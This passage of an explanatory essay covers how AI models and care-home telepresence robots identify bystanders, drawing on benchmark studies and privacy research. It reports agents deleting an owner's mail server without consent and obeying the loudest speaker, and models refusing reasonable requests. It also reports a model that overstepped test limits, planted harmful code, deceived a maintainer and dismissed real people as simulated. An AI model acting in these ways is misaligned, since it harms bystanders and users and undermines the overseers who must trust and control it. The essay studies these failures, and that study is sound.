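It's also unclear why the models did worse. The new cases contained fewer cues, but they were also unpublished, while the older cases may have been in the models' training data. Twelve cases about everyday personal dilemmas are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all six.

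### Stable answers can still be incomplete

Some of the same researchers later tested newer models on many more cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each original case, and did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant material (an emotional story, extra details or an unrelated chat).

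Nobody judged whether the lists were right. If the added material is irrelevant, a morally sensitive model should give much the same list with and without it, and software can measure that. The software turns each feature into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that features with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For an original list $F$ and a list $G$ from the altered case, the score is the average closeness of each feature in $F$ to its best match in $G$:

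$$\text{sim}(F \to G) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \max_{g \in G} \cos(f, g)$$

The researchers also calculated the score in the opposite direction, from $G$ to $F$. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so the answers had stayed largely the same. A much smaller model scored far lower, which suggests that the measure can detect instability.

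This is more encouraging than the 2025 results, but a stable list may still be incomplete. If a model omits the man across the table both before and after the researchers add irrelevant details, its answers can still match perfectly. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that gave the same generic list for every case would score as perfectly stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the original cases.

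An average can also stay high when a model leaves out one person. Suppose a model lists five features of the lounge call, including the man's objection to video. After someone adds irrelevant details, the model drops his objection and rewords the other four features, which match their originals at 0.92. The closest remaining match for the objection scores 0.6, about the level of an unrelated case. Comparing the original list with the new one therefore gives an average of (4 × 0.92 + 0.6) / 5, or about 0.86, equal to the best average in the study. Comparing the new list with the original gives 0.92, because all four remaining features were in the original.

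There is some reason to worry about such losses, because the added material changed the number of features in most comparisons. The researchers think the models were mostly dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but they accept that some changes could reflect real moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

Even when a model notices the same features, it may decide differently. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. MORPH-1K later reused these stories. In cases with a clearly better option, the unpleasant stories lowered one small model's probability of choosing it by about 30 percentage points on average. The study also tested two other small models and GPT-4.1. Its results do not contradict MORPH-1K, which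 tested newer models on a different task, but they show that irrelevant context can change what a model chooses. Comparing feature lists would not measure this effect.

### A feature is not yet a person

A model that lists "the privacy of others" as a feature of the lounge call has identified something important, but the list doesn't show how many people are affected, which of them the microphone can pick up, or whether turning the camera would help them. Such a list contributes mostly to the third of the four steps in finding stakeholders, identifying what people care about. The robot still needs to connect each feature to a particular person and to each of its options.

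The written cases, even the noisy ones, also mention everyone who matters, whereas a robot in a lounge has no written description of the woman in the corridor. It's harder in a care home to say in advance which details are irrelevant. Two experts agreed almost completely that the details added to a sample of 30 MORPH-1K cases did not matter morally. But an open door or a second cup of tea in a care home may look irrelevant and still be the only sign that someone is about to come back.

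A test of whether a model notices everyone affected would need to compare the model's list with a complete one. One way to do this is with a rubric, which awards points for particular items. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, grades the reasoning a model gives about a moral case as well as its conclusion. A rubric for the lounge could measure omissions directly by awarding one point for naming the people behind the robot and another for naming the resident upstairs. However, Kilov and colleagues describe writing such rubrics by hand as extremely expensive. A rubric would also miss anyone its writers had not thought of.

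### Choosing what a household robot should do

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents the test closest to the lounge scene, a benchmark called RobotValues with 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions. Each scene has an image from the robot's point of view, a description of its task, and several possible next actions. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could clean the slippery floor or try to comfort her. The researchers tested ten vision-language models, which take both images and text.

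When the models chose freely, they tended to favour actions that kept people safe or fitted their routines over actions that protected privacy. This is worrying for the lounge, where a call serves the receiver's wishes and routine but reduces the other residents' privacy.

The researchers then told each model which value to put first. Each model picked a correct action 65.3 to 79.7 per cent of the time when the instruction matched its default choice, but only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. In the conflicting cases, six of the ten models did worse than picking at random, which would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. A care home that simply instructed such a robot to put privacy first might therefore see little change.

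Some of these errors came from not understanding the actions. The researchers asked the models which value each action served. Where a model answered correctly, it did better at following a conflicting instruction, but was still right only 15.9 to 29.3 per cent of the time. A model told to protect privacy could often recognise that an action did so and still choose a different one.

Training one small model on part of the dataset raised its accuracy on conflicting instructions from 18 to 78 per cent on scenes it had not seen, so the failure is not inherent in the technology. All ten models were small enough for robotics researchers to run themselves. The study left out large general-purpose models, which might do better.

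### Who counts as affected in RobotValues

RobotValues explicitly defines a stakeholder as someone "materially affected" by the robot's immediate choice, meaning that the choice would directly change their body, possessions, schedule, routine, access to information or well-being. Living in the house is not enough to qualify, nor is an indirect connection to the choice. A visitor or an absent relative can qualify only if the scene contains a visible sign of what they have at stake, such as their belongings or a meal prepared for them.

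This rule is narrower than the formal test for stakeholders. It probably includes the man on camera, but only through his well-being, because "access to information" refers to what he can find out, not what others find out about him. It would probably exclude the resident upstairs, because the robot's choice affects her only through the care worker. It also omits promises and other claims that a person might have even if their well-being does not suffer.

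This rule was part of the instructions for a separate language model, which wrote each scene and its list of stakeholders. Language models then wrote each stakeholder's first-person reaction to each possible action, and used the reactions to work out which value the action served. The ten models under test saw only the image, the description and the actions, so they never had to apply the rule. They could choose well without identifying everyone affected, because the stakeholders' reactions had already shaped the options.

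The pictures also make stakeholders easier to notice. The instructions required the writing model to leave household members out of the scene unless they were stakeholders, so a model that counted everyone in view would rarely include anyone by mistake. About 61 per cent of the images show one person, 31 per cent show two, and fewer than 6 per cent show three or more, so the scenes are much less crowded than a busy lounge.

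The quality checks come closer to testing whether a model can judge a list of stakeholders. The model GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the people listed for each scene had a concrete stake in the robot's decision. On a sample of 100 scenes, its verdicts agreed well with the researchers' own, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure that penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. However, the checks did not test whether anyone was missing from the list.

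### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published rules on how a model should treat people who are not its principals. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that a model should give weight to such people's interests but treat their instructions as information, not as orders. If Claude is negotiating for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests.

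OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. Instructions from elsewhere, such as a web page or a quoted email, have no authority by default. The Spec is also meant to prevent serious harm to users and others, and it restricts what models may reveal about people's private lives.

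Suppose the man across the table tells the robot to switch its camera off. Under Anthropic's approach, the robot would not have to obey him, but it should treat his words as evidence of what he wants, and it could turn the camera towards the wall. Under the Model Spec, the robot would not have to obey him either, but it is less clear how much it would do for him, since a few minutes on a stranger's screen may be unwelcome without being a serious harm.

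Under both sets of rules, the robot must judge separately whether to follow each person's instructions and how much that person's interests count. The rules protect only the people the model has noticed.

### Agents that confuse orders with interests

Current agents often get the first of these judgments wrong. In Lia and Dipta's *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models carried out everyday tasks with apps, such as making payments. In some versions of a task, someone other than the user made a request that contradicted the user's stated goal. With this change alone, the agents failed, on average, about 42 per cent of the tasks they otherwise completed. The stronger models failed 55 per cent, so greater general ability did not solve the problem.

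We need to be careful when applying these results to bystanders, because Lia and Dipta designed the tasks so that giving way to the other person was always a mistake. An agent that ignored everyone except its user would do very well on them. It would behave badly in a lounge, where a neighbour's objection is often a good reason to change how the robot makes the call. Their study measures only whether agents know whom to obey, which is different from knowing whose interests to consider.

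In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with a group of agents that had email, a chat service and their own computers, and many of the researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner but also received messages from other people and agents. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with, whom their actions might affect, and what they owe to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully.

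An agent that is influenced most by the latest and loudest message would serve a quiet resident badly, because she has said nothing. Salience theory predicts that human managers would neglect her in a similar way. An agent could reproduce this bias without anyone having designed it to.

Sometimes the agents gave another person's wishes too much weight. In one case, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server without the owner's knowledge because someone else wanted a secret kept. The deletion was out of all proportion to what that person needed. A robot would make the same error on a smaller scale if it cut off a distressed resident's call because a neighbour looked annoyed.

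The agents also lost track of who could see their messages. One said it would reply only by email while posting related material in a public channel. A telepresence robot would make a similar mistake if it promised a resident privacy and then read her message aloud in the lounge. To avoid this, the robot has to know who can hear each of its outputs, as part of predicting what each option would do.

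The study was an exploratory search for failures, so it doesn't measure how often they occur. The researchers also record attempts that the agents resisted. The study does show that these problems arise when agents have real tools and deal with several people. A test with one user might never reveal them.

### Protecting one person at another's expense

Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) studies agents that speak to one person on behalf of another, the principal. Most of its test cases concern the principal's secrets, such as the lowest price a seller would accept for her car, but one category concerns the secrets of third parties. For example, if the principal has witnessed an incident and someone asks who else saw it, an agent that names the other witnesses has failed, even though it has revealed nothing about the principal.

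Li and Shi count it as a failure when an agent reveals something it should keep private or refuses a reasonable request. Of the 13 models in the study, nine failed in at most about 20 per cent of runs and three failed in more than half, and the two groups failed in different ways.

| Share of runs with each error, original cases | Refused a reasonable request | Revealed private information |
|---|---|---|
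| The nine models that failed least | 14% | 12% |
| The three models that failed most | 67% | 3% |

The three worst models rarely revealed secrets, mainly because they refused so often. A telepresence robot could protect privacy in the same way, by never placing a call from the lounge.

The researchers tried to reduce both errors, first with seven written rules and then with additional training. Neither method removed the trade-off, because settings that reduced leaks increased refusals and vice versa. The researchers argue that this is a structural limit, but tests of particular models and methods can't support so strong a conclusion. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind. The overall rates combine third-party secrets with five other categories, so they are weak evidence of how well the models protect bystanders.

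*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping agents in a test store where outsiders tried to mislead them, and sorted the harm by whether it fell on the user, sellers or the shopping platform. Over 3,168 runs, the agents did not reliably resist any of the 12 kinds of harm tested, and attempts aimed at sellers were the most likely to succeed.

The sellers are third parties here, since the agent works for the shopper. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier tests recorded only whether the user's task had suffered, so they missed any business that sellers lost. Harm to users could also go unnoticed, because about half of the attempts to harm them succeeded, yet the agent usually still completed the shopping. In a care home, a robot's log might show that every call had connected and every family was satisfied, but not how the calls had harmed the people sitting nearby.

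The rates from this study don't apply to the lounge, because nobody there is attacking the robot. The study's lesson for measurement is still useful, because a home can find harm to bystanders only if it records what happens to them.

### Knowing that people are real and acting anyway

An incident in July 2026 showed the gap between noticing and acting in a much more serious setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it tried to plant harmful code in a real software project and deceived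 the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The software maintainer was still clearly a bystander.

AISI replayed the situation in a simulation to test whether the model acted as it did because it did not realise it was dealing with a real person. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When the researchers asked it separately about the same situation, it often said that attacking would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account and reports similar results for models from other developers, although the problem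 was especially pronounced in this model.

In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It may have sincerely taken everything for a test, including the statement that the person was real. Its conclusion was correct in the replays, where nobody real was at risk, but false in the original incident, where the model had no good grounds for it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

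When identifying stakeholders, this kind of reasoning is worse than failing to notice someone. The model noticed the maintainer and could describe the harm to them, but then decided that there was nobody to harm. A care robot could make the same mistake less obviously. It might reason that a woman with her eyes closed is asleep, that people who are asleep don't mind cameras, and that the call may go ahead. Each step sounds plausible, but the robot would have dropped an inconvenient person from its list of stakeholders without any real evidence about what she wants.

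Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from being more considerate and how much from being better at recognising a test. A hacking exercise with the safeguards off is also weak evidence of how often a model would mistreat people during a video call.

If a care home asks a robot's language model who might be affected by a call from the lounge, it will learn only what the model says when asked. A better test would repeat the same request to the robot, changing one fact at a time: the lounge is empty, then a man is in view of the camera, then the same man has objected to video. If the robot correctly identifies him whenever he is present but places the call the same way in all three cases, it is not taking him into account.

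## What should a robot do when it is unsure who is affected?

A robot that doesn't know exactly who is in the lounge, or who would mind a call there, can overlook someone the call affects, such as a man in the corner whose face ends up on the screen. It can also be too cautious, treating so many people as possibly affected that it interrupts the whole room before every call or stops placing calls.

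These errors harm different people. If the robot overlooks the man in the corner, he is the one harmed, and he may never learn that a stranger saw him. If the robot is too cautious, the caller and the receiver lose most. Older family caregivers benefited most from the calls in Hung and colleagues' 2025 trial, and some of them may also find it hard to visit in person. An overly cautious robot can also bother the other residents by asking them several times an afternoon whether they mind.

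People usually notice when a robot is too cautious. A daughter whose calls keep failing will complain to the manager, but a man who doesn't know he was on screen will not. A home that adjusts its robot only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less cautious over time.

Listing an extra person adds little burden until the robot has to do something for them, such as ask a question or move the call.

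### When to ask first

A simple rule is to ask first when the expected loss from not asking exceeds the cost of asking:

$$n\,p\,L > C$$

Here $n$ is the number of other residents in the lounge, $p$ is the chance that any one of them objects to being on screen, $L$ is the loss to an objector whom the call shows anyway, and $C$ is the burden of one announcement to the room. As an invented example, suppose $p$ is 5 per cent, $L$ is 10 and $C$ is 1. With one other resident, the expected loss $npL$ is 0.5, so the robot places the call without asking. With two, the expected loss equals $C$. With five, it is 2.5, so the robot makes the announcement.

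The expected loss per resident is 0.5, as in the earlier example, where each of the five residents was certain to lose 0.5. Here, 19 residents in 20 lose nothing and one loses a great deal, so it is useful to find out who that one is. If the residents' views are independent, the chance that at least one of the five objects is about 23 per cent ($1 - 0.95^5$). About three in four announcements would therefore interrupt the room when no one objects, but the others prevent enough harm to justify them all.

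This depends on one announcement reaching everybody. If the robot had to approach each of the five residents separately, at a loss of 1 per question, asking them all would add a loss of 5 to prevent an expected loss of 2.5, so it would ask nobody.

The rule also assumes that everyone who objects will say so. If only a fraction $q$ of objectors speak up, asking prevents a loss of only $n\,p\,q\,L$. With five residents and $q$ at 30 per cent, that is 0.75, which is too little to justify asking under the rule. This is a serious problem in care homes, because the rule gives the robot less reason to ask people who are less able to object. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* cites figures showing that 70 per cent of residents in Canadian long-term care have dementia, though many of them can answer a question.

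The expected harm to these residents is still 2.5, so the robot should look for another way to prevent it. In the earlier example, taking the receiver to her bedroom caused her and the caller a combined harm of 0.6. That is less than the announcement would cause, so on these numbers the robot should move the call whenever two or more other residents are present. Asking is worthwhile mainly when moving would be harder, such as when the receiver is tired or shares her bedroom.

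The home also has to estimate $p$, and a questionnaire may produce a figure that is too low. Butler, Huang and colleagues surveyed people about robots that a distant worker would operate in their homes, in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (2015). People who saw a credit card, a pair of trousers or an untidy room in a picture or video were more concerned about privacy than an earlier group who had only read about them. A care home could therefore show residents a picture of their own lounge, taken from the robot's height, before asking whether they would mind.

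Even with accurate numbers, the rule doesn't account for what people are owed. Suppose the home has promised a man that he will never appear on video. If he is alone in the lounge with the receiver, the rule lets the robot film him without asking, because 0.5 is less than 1. But the promise holds however unlikely he is to object. The robot should keep him off the screen or get his agreement, and use the calculation only for people the home hasn't promised this. If the robot can't tell which residents have been promised this, it has to keep everyone it doesn't recognise off the screen. If the home promised to get permission, silence after an announcement isn't enough.

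### Acting on partial knowledge

Even if the robot asks carefully, it will sometimes have to act without knowing about everyone involved. Ramanayake and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the agent can use what it learns in later decisions. They compare the agent to people under time pressure, who also consider only a few of those involved, an analogy they take from Vanderelst and Winfield. If we accept this from a nurse, it seems unfair to demand more of a robot.

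The analogy works well for emergencies. A nurse who runs through the lounge to help a man who has collapsed is right not to stop and ask who minds the noise. But a family call can usually wait a minute, and a home can schedule many calls in advance, so lack of time is seldom a good excuse for overlooking someone in the lounge.

A bigger problem with the condition about learning is that the robot, like the Arnor phone agents, learns nothing from people who are overlooked and stay silent. Suppose 5 per cent of residents object to being on screen, but only one in five of them ever says so. A robot that counts complaints will estimate that 1 per cent object. With five residents present, it then calculates an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 2.5 and stops making announcements. That gives residents fewer chances to object, so the estimate may fall further below the true rate, even as more experience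 makes the robot more confident in it.

Ramanayake and colleagues require the agent to learn from its experience, and their argument doesn't justify continuing when it learns nothing. But a robot can't easily tell whether people in a lounge don't mind what it's doing or mind but don't complain, so other people have to supply that information.

Staff could talk to a random sample of the people who were in the lounge during a call. The sample has to be random, because otherwise staff will mostly hear from residents who would have spoken up anyway. The robot could also announce a few calls at random when the rule doesn't require it, accepting a small inconvenience to keep its estimate up to date. For residents who can't describe how they felt, someone who knows them well could watch how they behave during calls.

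Staff could also check the robot's reasoning. Ramanayake and colleagues want a robot to be able to explain why it broke a rule. If the explanation included the people it had considered, a care worker might notice that someone was missing. They also suggest that repeated attempts to override a rule may mean that the rule needs changing. In the lounge, the robot may also keep overriding a rule because it keeps overlooking the people whom the rule protects. Staff would need to find out which was the case before they relaxed the rule.

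Learning also doesn't protect the first person the robot harms. A home can reasonably let a robot learn by trial and error how loud a call should be, but not whether a resident minds a stranger seeing her undressed.

### Hiding people from the caller

The robot could filter the video instead of finding out who objects, so that a mistake does less harm. *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 140 people watched clips that a robot had filmed in an office. Certain objects in the clips were blurred, covered with a black box, painted over with the surrounding colours, or simplified like a cartoon. The cartoon effect was generally the weakest. The table compares the others.

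| What the filter was meant to hide | Example | Blurring | Black box or painting over |
|---|---|---|---|
| That anything is there | Computers and a television | No clear improvement on unfiltered video | Viewers identified fewer items, but still some |
| What kind of thing it is | A box in a hallway | Some viewers still saw something | No viewer described anything |
| Which particular one it is | The titles of two novels | Viewers identified about 6% of the titles | No viewer identified a title |

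A home therefore has to decide what to hide. Blurring may be enough if the man across the table only minds strangers seeing him eat. If he doesn't want anyone to know that he lives there, the daughter must not be able to recognise him. A black box would hide his face but draw attention to him, as happened when a viewer reported "2 laptops on chairs blocked by black squares". Painting over him avoids this, but his walking frame might still give him away, just as loose cables helped viewers guess where the computers were.

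Filters need not make a robot less useful. Hubers and colleagues also had 30 people drive a robot through an apartment and list the cleaning supplies there. For some drivers, the researchers had physically hidden the signs that children visited. These drivers found as many supplies as the others but were much less likely to think that children visited regularly. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, 18 people used a robot's arms to put objects in a box. Reducing their view to patches of false colour made no significant difference to how many objects they moved, but it limited how much they could find out when the researchers told them to snoop.

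But a daughter wants to see her mother's face, so the robot can't filter the whole picture. It has to choose whom to hide, which brings back the problem of detecting people. These experiments also used objects instead of people. Butler and colleagues warn that bystanders may remain uncomfortable even if they know about the filter.

Older people's reactions support this warning. In *I Don't Want to Become a Number*, a study in Bologna, Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024) showed 13 older adults and 16 care professionals and technical staff live video of themselves through four filters. The older adults liked blurring and pixelation least, and one said "you can still see that it is me". Most preferred a filter that replaced them with a computer-drawn figure, although a therapist pointed out that relatives would still know who it was. Participants were divided on a filter that removed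 the person entirely, partly because they couldn't tell whether it was working.

The system in Bologna was for monitoring the participants themselves, so unlike a bystander, they stood to gain from the camera. Even so, they were reluctant to share blurred or pixelated video with anyone outside their family, and the caller who sees a bystander is from a different family.

Neustaedter, Greenberg and Boyle (2006) had already found, in *Blur Filtration Fails to Preserve Privacy for Home-Based Video Conferencing*, that blurring could not balance privacy with awareness in risky situations at home. Techniques have improved since then. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) presents a method that takes a logical statement of what must not appear in live video and conceals those things. A home could use such a method to hide every face except the receiver's, but it would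 still have to deal with the sound.

### Changing the call instead of the picture

When the robot is unsure who is present, the most useful measures are those that protect people it hasn't noticed. It can turn its camera towards a wall and lower the volume without knowing who is in the room. The robot in *Care partner experience with telepresence robots in long-term care during COVID-19 pandemic* could not record or store anything, though a caller could still film their own screen.

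Switching to audio only leaves the neighbours within earshot. It also removes much of what makes these robots valuable, since people in the studies that Hung and colleagues reviewed in 2022 felt closer when they could see each other. Some residents still preferred an ordinary phone call, and in one study they found a mobile phone easier to hear. For a resident who can hold one, a phone would also keep the neighbours off camera and prevent them from hearing much of what the caller says.

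Moving the call to the resident's room protects people in the lounge whether or not the robot has detected them. For the research interviews in *Using telepresence robots as a tool to engage patient and family partners*, staff put the robot in the resident's room and then left so that the conversation would be private. Moving the robot takes staff time, and there may be a roommate in the room, whose consent some American states require for a camera.

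Residents could instead state their preferences in advance, so that the robot doesn't have to ask before every call. A general yes or no is too crude, because in Bologna people's choice of filter depended on the room and on who would be watching. A resident might accept being seen by a neighbour's daughter in the lounge but not at lunch. The robot also has to recognise residents to apply their preferences.

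A visible marker, such as a badge, could avoid that by letting a resident opt out without the robot knowing who she is. Mujirishvili and colleagues describe earlier systems that stop a camera from capturing people who wear a particular token or make a gesture. However, a resident might forget her badge, and if she wore it, everyone in the lounge would see that she had objected. It would be safer if residents wore the badge to show they were happy to appear on screen, because anyone who forgot it would then be kept off the screen.

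Calling a care worker brings in someone who knows the residents, and homes can reduce the disruption to the other people in her care by planning video calls in advance. Austbø et al. (2025) found that video calls in care homes depend on information flow, resources and scheduling. If staff know that a daughter calls at three, they can decide where her mother should be for the call before the robot has to ask anyone.

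### Consent when a resident has dementia

Asking people first can distress them. *Distributed agency in HRI* describes a study that took a robot into a home for people with severe dementia. The researchers did not approach residents with questions, because having to make decisions easily overwhelms people with the condition. Legal guardians gave consent instead. Staff and researchers stayed close enough to intervene, and only the residents initiated close or physical contact with the robot.

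This is a good model for people with severe dementia, but many others can speak for themselves. Residents as well as family members signed consent forms for *Care partner experience with telepresence robots*. In *Connecting the person with dementia and family* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2014), five people with dementia each took part in at least six robot calls with a relative over six weeks. A woman who could not follow a consent form might still know whether she wants to be on a screen now. The robot, or preferably someone she knows, could ask her that simply and accept her answer.

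A guardian's consent should not be enough on its own. If a resident turns away from the screen or becomes frightened, the robot should end the call or move out of her sight, even if her guardian has signed a form. A lack of distress is weaker evidence of what she wants, because she may not understand that the person on the screen can see her.

Families also have a conflict of interest. The daughter who wants to call may be the one who makes legal decisions for her mother, so she would be approving her own call. Her authority covers only her mother. The home also needs consent from the woman at the next table or her representative, and neither has a particular reason to agree, since they gain nothing from the call.

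### Who should set the policy?

The robot can't determine how bad an unwanted appearance on screen is compared with an interruption, so somebody has to choose values for $L$ and $C$. Different groups would choose differently. Families might emphasise missed calls, while staff might emphasise the time they spend sorting out objections. In their review, Leineweber and colleagues list conflicts between stakeholder groups as one of the unsettled questions. If only families and staff set the values, none of the people choosing will share a bystander's interests.

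Staff may also misjudge what residents want. In Bologna, the care professionals and technical staff mostly named privacy as an obstacle to the cameras, but most of the older adults thought the benefits outweighed the privacy concerns. Residents, including those with dementia, can help make such judgments. Three of the ten team members for Hung and colleagues' 2022 review were living with dementia, and they helped analyse the data.

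A policy will also need revision. In Hung and colleagues' 2026 study, robots became part of daily life through continuing negotiation among the people involved. A home could review its rules when a new resident arrives or someone's dementia progresses. It could then tell everyone what the robot will do, so that its behaviour surprises nobody, as Ramanayake and Nallur recommend.

Residents can vote on general matters, such as when calls may take place in the lounge, but a vote is a poor way to decide whether a particular person appears on screen. The oldest participant in Bologna, an 87-year-old woman, was the only one of the 13 older adults to reject the cameras outright. In a care home she would be outvoted, but the robot would still have to keep her off screen.
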